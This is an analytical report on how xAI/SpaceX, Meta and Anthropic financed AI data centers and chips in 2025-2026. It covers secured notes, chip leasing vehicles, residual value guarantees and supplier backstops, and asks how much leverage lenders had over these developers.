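The press correctly reported in 2025 that xAI was paying 12.5% on its debt. That June, the company issued $3 billion of secured notes at that rate and took out $2 billion of loans. Half of the loans also carried a fixed 12.5% rate, and the other half floated at 7.25 percentage points above SOFR. The guarantors included the subsidiary that held the data center campus.

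At 12.5%, interest on $5 billion is about $625 million a year, or a fifth of the AI business's 2025 revenue. The notes' principal was due all at once in June 2030, when xAI would probably have needed a new loan to pay it off.

The lenders never had the chance to refuse a request, because SpaceX repaid the whole $5 billion in March 2026, after the merger. It paid $739 million in early-repayment penalties. Those penalties and roughly eight months of interest gave the lenders a return of about 23%. The high rate was costly for xAI's owners, but it did not slow construction.

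### The leasing vehicle

Repayment of a loan to xAI depended on the whole company. In October 2025, the press reported a plan that would let lenders rely more on the chips. A special purpose vehicle would raise up to $12.5 billion of debt and about $7.5 billion of equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia. It would spend nearly all of this $20 billion on Nvidia products, buying chips for Colossus 2 and leasing them to xAI for five years. The lease payments would repay the vehicle's lenders and provide a return to its shareholders.

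The deals that closed were smaller. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by Valor Equity Partners. The money went toward a $5.4 billion purchase of chips and related equipment for lease to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia invested in the fund as an "anchor Limited Partner", but Apollo did not disclose the amount.

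Valor and Apollo then repeated the deal. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors, describes another $5.4 billion purchase in February, funded with $3.5 billion of debt at 7.375% and $1.9 billion of equity. The debt matures in February 2031, and the lease runs for five years.

SpaceX lists three leases with Valor. The first also seems to have financed $5.4 billion, because the debt recorded for it at the end of 2025 and the payments made by then total that amount. If the third was the same size, the vehicles bought about $16 billion of equipment, roughly four-fifths of the October plan. Equity covered 35% of the cost, close to the planned 37.5%.

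Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* put the lease obligations at $20 billion, the total that SpaceX must pay over the life of the three leases, including the investors' return. This is a different sum from the similar figure for the planned purchase. On the two cheaper leases, SpaceX pays about $6.6 billion for what is probably $5.4 billion of equipment. If the payments are spread evenly over five years, that is equivalent to borrowing at a little over 8%. The true rate is probably higher, because SpaceX had already paid $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026, about twice what even installments would have required.

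The financing company in each deal holds title to the chips, and xAI runs them. xAI rents them under a triple net lease, so it pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. It is also responsible for power, cooling and staff. Valor's investors own the chips when the lease ends, so they gain or lose depending on how well old chips hold their value.

US accounting rules do not treat equipment as sold if the seller leases it back for most of its useful life. SpaceX therefore keeps xAI's leased chips on its balance sheet and records the money from Valor as debt. In March 2026, that debt stood at $9.0 billion for the first two leases.

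### If the payments stop

If xAI stopped paying, Valor's vehicle could take back the chips without foreclosing, because it already owns them. If the vehicle then failed to pay its own lenders, they could claim the chips, because they have the first claim on the vehicle's assets.

Removing the chips would be as unattractive for Valor as for CoreWeave's lenders. SpaceX's prospectus mentions sublease and access agreements with Valor alongside the leases, and these may let Valor reach the chips or bring in another tenant without moving them. But SpaceX or its partners would still own the building and the power supply, so a new tenant would need their cooperation.

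SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments on all three leases. If SpaceX's AI business missed a payment, the financiers' easiest remedy would probably be to demand the money from SpaceX. The chips would keep running as long as SpaceX could pay.

Valor also has reasons to be patient. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts the economic stake he controls through funds at 4%. That stake was worth about $70 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation of the June share sale. Each leasing vehicle has only $1.9 billion of equity, much of it from other investors. If Valor seized the chips and SpaceX's share price fell by 3%, Gracias's funds would lose more than the entire equity of one vehicle. SpaceX has disclosed no such stake held by Apollo's funds or the other lenders, which would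 be more likely to press for payment.

### SpaceX takes over the debts

The merger on February 2, 2026 valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. It also put SpaceX in technical default on a $1.5 billion credit line, because xAI and X brought more debt into SpaceX's subsidiaries than the contract allowed. The banks waived the breach a month later. SpaceX had not drawn on the line, so the banks had no loans to call in and would have gained little by refusing the waiver.

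On the day of the waiver, SpaceX also took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. It used the money to repay the old debts of xAI and X. xAI had paid 7.25 percentage points above SOFR on its floating-rate loan, while SpaceX paid at most 1.75 points above SOFR.

Lenders were relying on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, rather than the AI business. Starlink accounts for most of SpaceX's connectivity division, which earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025. The bridge loan protects that income by barring SpaceX from selling the Starlink assets outside the group. It also requires SpaceX to keep its net debt, as the contract defines it, below 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs.

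SpaceX's public share sale in June raised $86 billion, far more than all of xAI's earlier funding rounds combined. The buyers got about 1% of the votes, while Musk kept roughly 84% because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. Removing him as chief executive or chairman requires a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds more than 90% of those shares. New shareholders who disapprove can sell their shares but can't make SpaceX stop a training run.

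SpaceX also rents out capacity in its clusters. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. Citing a draft of the prospectus, Morningstar also reports that SpaceX built the first two clusters of Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual cost. Morningstar calculates that Anthropic's rent could repay the investment in under a month. But $2.7 million per megawatt can cover only the building and its equipment, since the chips and other computing hardware cost about ten times as much. The low building cost helps explain why SpaceX's largest financings for its clusters have been for chips.

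### The $44 billion lease

By October 2026 SpaceX wanted to borrow another $40 billion for Nvidia chips. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, placed it between mature companies such as Google and startups such as OpenAI, an awkward position for a borrower. Investors reacted badly to news of the borrowing plan.

One measure of their worry is the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Insuring $1 million of SpaceX's debt for five years cost about $11,000 a year in June and $19,400 in early October, according to 张 in *SpaceX债券遭抛售、CDS飙至新高，400亿借贷计划引发市场担忧*. The October price implies about a 3% chance of default each year, by the same calculation that gave about 18% for CoreWeave's bonds.

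张 reports that the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas presented to 40 clients, none of whom said they owned SpaceX shares. Some doubted, on commercial grounds, that the company could become an important supplier of frontier models.

SpaceX had to pay more to borrow as fears about AI spread. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, reported on October 22 that the lowest-rated part of the debt would cost about 8.3% and the part backed by chips about 7.75%. Four days later, Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, reported that the most expensive part would cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive of SpaceX's first bonds. Over a five-year lease, that difference would raise yearly payments by less than 6%.

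The financing has the same basic structure as the Valor deals. An Apollo-managed entity leases the equipment to SpaceX, which keeps operational control (24/7 Wall St., *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease in the largest AI equipment financing*, 2026). The financing had grown to $44 billion by the time it closed in late November, with Goldman Sachs and BlackRock also involved, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (2026). At Bernstein's two estimates of rack prices, $44 billion would buy between 1.4 and 1.6 GW of Vera Rubin capacity, more than all of Colossus 2 has today.

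The deal grew while the market's view of SpaceX worsened. *在科技股引发的信贷下滑中，SpaceX违约风险创历史新高* (第一财经, 2026) reported in early November that the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt had reached a record. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would bring tighter AI regulation and more scrutiny of Musk. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record* (Duprey, 2026) reported that the cost was at a record again at the end of the month. Fear of regulation can therefore raise a developer's borrowing costs, but here it came too late or was too weak to stop the largest chip financing on record.

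SpaceX can probably afford the payments for now. Its AI revenue rose 830% in the third quarter and passed Starlink's for the first time, mostly because it was renting out computing capacity, 第一财经 reports. The new lease would cost around $11 billion a year if it runs for five years at about 8%, and the Valor leases cost about $4 billion a year. Anthropic's rent of $15 billion a year would just cover both.

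Either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, according to the news site SpaceWar. CoreWeave's lenders would not accept a contract like that as their main security. SpaceX's lenders can fall back on Starlink, but an independent developer would have nothing similar to offer. The right to end the contract also gives Anthropic some power over SpaceX, probably more than any single lender has, though Anthropic would need somewhere else to run its models before it could use that power.

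### How much depended on Musk

xAI raised a great deal before SpaceX stood behind it. By the end of 2025 it had sold shares for more than $30 billion, borrowed $5 billion and leased its first batch of chips from Valor, with a guarantee only from an xAI company. A loss-making developer with a less famous founder might have managed some of this, since investors in 2025 were eager to own AI companies and Nvidia was willing to help its customers.

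Musk made the largest difference to how much xAI could borrow and at what cost. Lenders who had charged xAI 12.5% accepted a much lower margin once SpaceX owed the money, and lent $20 billion in a single loan. According to Apollo's summary of the February lease, the SpaceX guarantee supported an investment-grade rating. Without SpaceX, xAI could probably have completed the first Colossus and part of the second, but it is hard to see who would have leased it another $44 billion of chips. Gracias, an investor friendly to Musk, was also willing to create a new kind of fund for xAI's chips.

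The loan covenants described in SpaceX's prospectus limit debt, claims on assets, the sale of major businesses and changes in what the company does. None of them concerns the safety of AI models. The rights attached to xAI's preferred shares cover dividends, repayment, conversion and votes. An investor may have asked for safety commitments in private, but there is no public sign that anyone made funding conditional on them.

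Plaintiffs began suing xAI, and later SpaceX, in January 2026, the month Apollo announced its first Valor deal. They alleged that people had used Grok's image tools to make explicit images of women and children without consent. The lawsuits gave financiers an obvious occasion to ask about the alleged harm. They were a weaker test of whether financiers would restrain the company than evidence of a catastrophic danger would be, because SpaceX could probably pay the damages. Still, the banks provided the bridge loan in March, and in June investors bought $86 billion of shares under a prospectus that listed the lawsuits.

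## Meta's Hyperion: a data center owned by a separate company

At Hyperion, a Meta campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, a separate company owns the land, buildings and power equipment. Meta will rent them and install its own computers. This is the reverse of Colossus, where SpaceX owns the buildings and leases many of the chips. Unlike xAI, Meta could easily have borrowed the money itself. The credit rating agency S&P rates Meta AA-, the fourth-highest grade. At the end of 2025, debt was about 4% of Meta's total financing, counting its shares at market value.

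Meta began building Hyperion in December 2024 as its sole owner. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta (Meta, 2025). Most of the venture's money came from Beignet Investor LLC, a special purpose vehicle that sold $27.3 billion of notes. The notes pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the sale the largest investment-grade corporate debt issue in US history. The bond manager Pimco bought nearly $18 billion of the notes.

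### Why Meta did not borrow directly

Borrowing through Beignet cost more than borrowing directly. Van Nieuwerburgh's lecture slides put the difference at 1.2 percentage points, or $5.7 billion of extra interest over the life of the notes. Meta will pay that extra interest through its rent.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta used the arrangement to protect its share price. Investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company, and tens of billions of dollars of debt and buildings in its accounts would make it look more like a utility. Meta's shares were worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so the arrangement pays for itself if it keeps the share price even half a percent higher. That benefit depends on investors giving less attention to obligations outside the accounts, which is harder to count on now that rating agencies and the press discuss them openly.

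A tenant records rent for later lease periods only if it is likely enough to renew, and Van Nieuwerburgh's slides put the threshold at 70%. Meta's first lease lasts four years, and Meta considers the chance of renewal to be below that threshold, so it doesn't record the later rent. Meta has also promised to compensate the venture if it leaves and the campus has lost value, but it doesn't record that promise either, because it considers the payment improbable.

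Van Nieuwerburgh slightly overstates the case in arguing that one of the two is certain to cost Meta money, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for a high enough price. S&P relied on this possibility when it left the promise out of its measure of Meta's debt. According to the bond-market publication IFR, S&P cited "significant headroom" between the guaranteed amount and an independent appraisal of the campus. But Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less computing, and other possible buyers may need less then too, so the campus could sell for less than its appraised value.

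Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged the decision to keep the venture off Meta's balance sheet as a key audit matter, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Meta says it is not the venture's "primary beneficiary", which broadly means the party that directs the activities with the most effect on the venture's finances and takes a significant share of its gains or losses. Hyperscalers as a group have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion are not on their balance sheets, according to a Moody's finding cited by Van Nieuwerburgh.

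Meta can also give up all or part of the campus every four years, which is roughly how often it would replace the equipment inside.

### What the $27 billion pays for

Meta puts the cost of developing the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure at about $27 billion. The campus will have a capacity of 2.064 GW, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. That works out at $13 billion per gigawatt, close to the usual cost of everything except the computing equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, the equipment would cost Meta roughly another $50 billion. The outside investors are therefore paying for about a third of the cluster.

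Other sources give different totals. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the investment at about $30 billion, counting the notes and $3.1 billion of equity. The extra money probably covers interest during construction. Beignet owes about $1.8 billion of interest a year from the start, but Meta pays no rent until the campus opens, which Meta expects in 2029.

The sources also disagree about how much Blue Owl's investors put in. Van Nieuwerburgh says the funds paid $2.5 billion for their 80% stake, whereas Meta announced a cash contribution of about $7 billion. Both figures can be right if some of the $7 billion came from the notes, and Meta said that debt would fund part of Blue Owl's capital. In that case, debt makes up about 90% of the total. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation of material on the deal, counts the whole $7 billion as equity and puts the debt share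 at 78%. The 90% figure fits Meta's announcement better.

The larger figure of $50 billion refers to a bigger project. In July 2026 Meta announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 GW and be the sole owner of the added part, according to 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026).

### Leases and the guarantee

Meta manages the construction and bears the risk of delays and cost overruns, so the noteholders do not have to put in more money if the campus goes over budget. Once the campus opens, Meta will be its only tenant. The first lease runs for four years, and Meta can extend it four times, until 2049.

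The notes mature in the same year, and Beignet repays them gradually from Meta's rent. To reassure lenders that four-year leases would repay 24-year notes, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, the campus goes up for sale. Meta then pays the difference if the sale price is below a guaranteed minimum:

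payment = max(0, guaranteed minimum − sale price)

The 16 years cover every point at which Meta can decline to renew. The last is at the end of year 16. If Meta renews then, it must pay rent under the fifth lease until the notes mature.

Meta says its payment is capped but has not published the cap for Hyperion. Meta (2026) gave more detail about a similar guarantee for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The guaranteed minimum there starts at about $13 billion and falls over time, and Meta can owe at most the difference between that minimum and the property's value. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides describe the amounts at Hyperion as large enough to pay off the notes.

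To see who would bear a loss, suppose a site costs $100, funded by $90 of debt at 6.58% and $10 of equity. The debt is repayable in 20 equal yearly installments, so the venture still owes $80 after four years. Meta then leaves, when the guaranteed minimum is $85. Assume that lenders are paid first from the proceeds and the venture's owners share the rest.

| Sale price | Meta pays under the guarantee | Lenders receive | Left for the venture's owners |
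|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $0 | $80 | $10 |
| $60 | $25 | $80 | $5 |
| $30 | $55 | $80 | $5 |

Lenders recover all their money in all three cases. If the site sells for $60, Blue Owl's funds get back $4 of the $8 they invested, and Meta gets $1 for its own stake. Meta's net cost is $24. If Meta had owned the site and borrowed the money itself, it would have had to add $20 to the proceeds of the same sale to repay the debt. So Meta bears nearly all of a large fall in value, much as an owner with a mortgage would, and it also protects part of Blue Owl's investment.

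If the cap on Meta's payment were lowered to $40, the lenders would lose $10 in the last row, because the $30 from the sale and the $40 from Meta would total only $70.

At Hyperion's actual size, Beignet would owe about $24 billion after four years on the same repayment schedule. If the campus then sold for half its $27 billion cost, Meta would have to pay at least $10.7 billion to clear the notes. That is less than a tenth of what Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026.

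### A coverage ratio of 1.12

Beignet's debt service coverage ratio is reportedly 1.12. Schmedders attributes this figure to Van Nieuwerburgh, while MTS traces it to a blogger's reconstruction of S&P's report, so the exact number is uncertain. If it is right, a fall of about 11% in the cash available for debt payments would use up the margin over those payments. If the debt is repaid in equal yearly installments, the payments would be about $2.5 billion a year and the margin about $300 million.

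Schmedders calls this "wafer-thin", which it would be for a business with many customers and unpredictable sales. Beignet depends on one tenant, which reportedly also pays the running costs, so its cash flow should hardly vary as long as Meta stays. If Meta stopped paying, even a ratio of 1.35, like the one CoreWeave's lenders asked for in May 2026, would not protect Beignet's lenders. They are relying on Meta's ability to pay its rent or, if it leaves, to honor the guarantee.

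Another deal supports this reading. The rating agency KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a data center in Michigan, apparently the one that Oracle will use. These notes have a coverage ratio of 1.14, slightly better than Beignet's, and their repayment does not depend on the tenant renewing its lease, yet they are rated four notches lower than Beignet's. The two ratings come from different agencies, but Oracle's own credit rating is also far below Meta's.

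The guarantee also made the notes easy to sell. Lenders competed heavily for the deal once Meta had agreed to the guarantee, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The notes soon rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar. Investors treated them more like US government bonds than a bet on AI, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now* (2026).

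### El Paso and the warning from S&P

Meta used the same structure again in July 2026, this time with funds managed by BlackRock. Meta said it had chosen BlackRock after a "highly competitive process", so an investment firm that disapproved of Meta would have been easy to replace.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Planned capacity | 2.06 GW | 1 GW |
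| Owners | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Vehicle and notes | Beignet, $27.3 billion, due 2049 | Sopaipilla, about $12.5 billion, due 2048 |
| Interest above US Treasuries | 2.25 points | 2.875 points |
| Expected opening | 2029 | From 2028 |

Demand was weaker the second time. Investors placed about $20 billion of orders, only 1.6 times the amount on offer, according to 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026). Strong demand usually pushes the interest margin down, but it stayed close to the banks' initial level. Still, the vehicle sold slightly more notes than planned. The wider margin adds about $80 million a year to interest costs at first, which is negligible next to Meta's budget.

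On October 30, 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. It thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI, and it could not tell how long the heavy spending would last, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. In the third quarter, Meta spent $2.1 billion more on capital projects than its operations brought in, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Revises Meta Outlook to Negative Amid Spending and Cash-Flow Uncertainty* (2026).

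A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within the next two years. Schmedders reports that S&P made the same change to the debt of Beignet and Sopaipilla. The two campuses are in different states and have different majority owners, but both depend on Meta's rent and guarantees, so buying both sets of notes did not spread an investor's risk much. A downgrade would probably lower the price of notes already sold. The main effect on Meta would be a higher cost for its next borrowing, though it would still be a strong borrower if its rating fell one notch.

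By late October, Pimco had sold about half of its Beignet notes. As the anchor investor, it had bought them at a discount, and it sold about $3 billion of them within six to eight months, while they traded above face value, according to 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. Pimco was taking profits, and it later bought $4 billion of a SpaceX financing. Other investors now hold the Beignet notes it sold, and Beignet kept the money Pimco originally paid. Sales like these can affect Meta only by making its next financing vehicle more expensive.

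### What the lenders can control

The noteholders' best chance to refuse funding came in October 2025, more than three years before the campus is due to open. They bought all $27.3 billion of the notes in a single sale, so they have no later installment to withhold. Beignet repays the notes gradually from rent, so it should not need to refinance them either.

Pimco came closest to having a veto, because it bought about two-thirds of the notes. If it had refused, Meta would have had to persuade other lenders to buy many more of the notes, or borrow in its own name at a lower interest rate. If Meta had borrowed directly, it would have lost the accounting advantage but could still have built the campus. Meta has since chosen to own the roughly 3 GW expansion of Hyperion without a partner.

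Once the campus opens, Meta will supply the computers and decide what runs there. It also manages the property for the venture. The noteholders have claims on the venture's property and on the payments Meta owes it. If Meta stopped paying, the venture or its lenders could try to evict it, and Meta would struggle to find another site with 2 GW of power. The average wait for a grid connection is four years, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides. Eviction would be a serious threat, but Meta can avoid it by paying the rent.

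Meta's announcements about the two campuses cover ownership, costs, leases and guarantees, but not how it uses the computing. According to MTS, only large institutional investors can see the offering document that contains Hyperion's full lease and covenants, so there could be a restriction on use that isn't public. KBRA published some of the lease terms for the Michigan data center, including two rules about who occupies the building. The tenant needs the landlord's written consent to transfer the lease to an outside company, but it can usually sublet without consent.

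## Anthropic: chip leases guaranteed by suppliers, then a public share sale

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Meta could back its own financing vehicle because lenders trusted it to pay. Anthropic had no public credit rating and no sister company like SpaceX to guarantee its rent. Yet by August 2026 Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

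Separate companies, not Anthropic, borrowed this money, and they own the chips and buildings that Anthropic uses. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, promised to cover most of the possible losses on the chips. Google made a similar but more limited promise for the buildings.

### The chip leases

On June 9, 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced AI XPV Platform, the vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic (Broadcom, 2026). The first deal covers more than 1 GW of capacity. The three companies hope to finance more than 20 GW in the same way through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the first deal's price, that would take as much as $700 billion.

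Besides the $24 billion tranche at 5.75% and the $4.5 billion junior tranche at 8.5%, the vehicle has a $6 billion senior tranche, which Broadcom also backstops and which pays one percentage point more than US Treasuries.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, cites press reports that shareholders put about $800 million of equity into the vehicle, or 2% of the total. In the vehicles that lease chips to xAI, equity covered 35% of the cost. Equity normally absorbs losses before lenders do, so lenders worry more when there is less of it. Here, Broadcom's promise provides most of that protection.

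The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. They have little chance to change their minds about Anthropic between stages. Apollo's law firm, Latham & Watkins, describes the money as "committed, certain capital" in *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026).

If Anthropic pays off all three tranches in equal installments over five years, and Treasuries yield about 4%, the lease will cost about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced the plan. By May 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so when Broadcom announced the deal in June, the payments would equal about 17% of revenue.

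### What happens after a default

If Anthropic defaults and Broadcom takes over the lease, Broadcom has to pay the rent and find another user for the racks. If Broadcom arranges a sale instead, the senior lenders have first claim on the proceeds, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall, up to its maximum. The junior lenders receive money only after the senior lenders have been repaid in full, and the vehicle's shareholders come last.

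Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle owes $20 billion of senior debt and $3 billion of junior debt, and Broadcom chooses a sale.

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom adds | Junior lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion | $0 |

The senior lenders are repaid in full in all three cases, so they have little reason to study Anthropic closely. They need to know whether Broadcom can pay. The junior lenders, however, depend on Anthropic and on the resale value of the racks.

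Cape Fear Advisors found Broadcom's maximum payment, $29 billion, in the company's June quarterly report. Press reports had called the amount undisclosed. The maximum is a little less than the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will start paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive. The amount at risk grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the racks would sell for after a default. Fewer companies use Google's chips than Nvidia's, so the most likely buyer or new tenant would be Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

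The $29 billion is a lot of money for Broadcom, which had $87.7 billion in shareholders' equity and $62.7 billion in long-term debt according to the same quarterly report (Broadcom, 2026). Nvidia has supported its customers in similar ways, but the journalists Campbell and Pau called Broadcom's promise the bigger gamble because Broadcom has less money.

### What the backstop was worth

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between that tranche and the junior debt comes to $660 million a year on the full $24 billion. Broadcom's support can have saved Anthropic at most that much a year on this tranche, and the saving shrinks as Anthropic repays. If Anthropic repays in equal installments over five years, the maximum saving averages about $430 million a year, or $2.2 billion in total.

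Anthropic could have afforded to pay that much more, since even $660 million was only 1.4% of its annualized revenue in May 2026. The support was probably cheap for Broadcom too. If lenders priced the risk about right, a 7% profit margin on $35 billion of equipment would more than cover it.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay its quarterly fees on equipment leased from Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over three years, a $1 billion note grows to $1.31 billion at 9% and $1.47 billion at 13%. This is expensive credit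 for a company with plenty of cash, but it would help Anthropic keep its chips if it ran short of cash, when other lenders would be least willing to lend.

### Five buildings and Google's promise

Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity to house and power the racks. They will rent all of it to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which Anthropic pays. The sites range from 168 MW at Abernathy to 430 MW at Meridian Arc, and each has its own developer and debt. Epoch AI points out that using several developers speeds up the work, because each already controls a site with permits and a grid connection.

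TeraWulf, a company that started in Bitcoin mining, is the developer of the 378 MW Lake Mariner project. Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, and TeraWulf committed to fund the buildings through completion. As TeraWulf delivers each building, Fluidstack starts paying rent, which repays the debt. The lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options.

If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

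The debt costs two percentage points more than the chip vehicle's $24 billion tranche, although Google is financially stronger than Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that investors were worried about construction delays and the conditions on Google's support. Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease does, so until then lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the work.

The lenders rely first on Fluidstack's rent and then on Google, so they depend only indirectly on Anthropic's promise to pay. TeraWulf has since signed a lease directly with Anthropic for a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion over 20 years. But Cape Fear Advisors reports that TeraWulf expects an unnamed company with an investment-grade rating to support the payments on that lease.

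### A larger deal on worse terms

By October 2026, AI companies were finding it much harder to borrow. Worldwide AI debt issuance had fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Anthropic was then seeking an even larger chip financing, called Project North Star. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, described the completed deal on October 26.

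| | AI XPV, June 2026 | North Star, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Capacity | More than 1 GW | About 1.5 GW |
| Senior debt, with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt, without it | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Return on the junior debt | 8.5% | More than 10% |

The figure for the junior return is what Anthropic offered Blackstone a week before the deal (Chang 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). It may include fees as well as interest. Blackstone committed $9 billion, about half of the junior debt.

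The deal nearly failed because some of the banks thought the pay was too low for the risk and considered withdrawing, according to *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the final weekend negotiating with bank executives. The banks stayed after he agreed to higher interest rates and a stronger promise to cover losses.

As far as is known, no lender to xAI or Meta came as close to refusing as these banks did. But they objected to the terms, which Broadcom improved within days. A higher interest rate would have been less likely to settle an objection to what Anthropic was building.

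Broadcom's new promise resembles Meta's residual value guarantee:

payment = max(0, 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount − sale value of the racks)

The senior loans are about 69% of the financing, so a floor of 72.5% should cover them with a little to spare. If Anthropic owed the full $63 billion and the racks were worthless, Broadcom would have to pay $45.7 billion. Its guarantees across both deals could then reach about $75 billion, or 85% of its shareholders' equity in May. The two guarantees are unlikely to peak at the same time, because Anthropic will be paying down the first lease while the second set of racks arrives. Still, the credit rating agency Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it did several such deals in quick succession.

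The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to reduce their exposure, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. If investors refuse to buy them, the banks will have to keep the loans or sell at a loss, and they can't make Anthropic bear the consequences because they have already committed the money.

### Did lenders trust Anthropic?

Epoch AI studied Anthropic's buildout and concluded in August 2026 that a shortage of financing probably won't limit the growth of frontier computing soon. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when it was small, and some had accepted the risk of lending without a supplier's support. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown since then, so they can commit to larger payments. Epoch AI also expected each successful deal to reassure more institutions and make the next one larger and cheaper.

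There is good evidence that money was available, but weaker evidence that lenders trusted Anthropic. Only the $4.5 billion junior tranche, 9% of the total, came without support from Broadcom or Google. Epoch AI writes that much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. That may be true of the buildings, but according to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom still described its financial partners for the chips as "in discussions" in its April filing. So the lenders who committed money while Anthropic was small were mostly relying on Google.

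North Star came less than three months after Epoch AI's article and fits only part of its forecast. The deal was nearly twice the size of the first, and lenders put in about four times as much without Broadcom's support, which suggests they trusted Anthropic itself more. But the borrowing was more expensive, and the banks wanted more from Broadcom before they would lend.

Most of the money in both chip deals depended on Broadcom's guarantee, so Broadcom could have stopped either deal, at least until Anthropic found another guarantor. Few companies could replace Broadcom, because a guarantor needs excellent credit and a reason to want the cluster built.

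Guarantors usually back these leases because they sell the equipment. Broadcom would have risked a very large order for its own products if it had refused to support North Star. Google's motives are more mixed. It profits from the chips and owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, but it also competes with Anthropic and might welcome a smaller rival. If Google refused in order to hold back a competitor, it would slow Anthropic but not necessarily make anyone safer, since Google could use the same chips itself.

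### The share sale

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company to raise that money, which would buy 2 GW of capacity outright at about $40 billion per GW.

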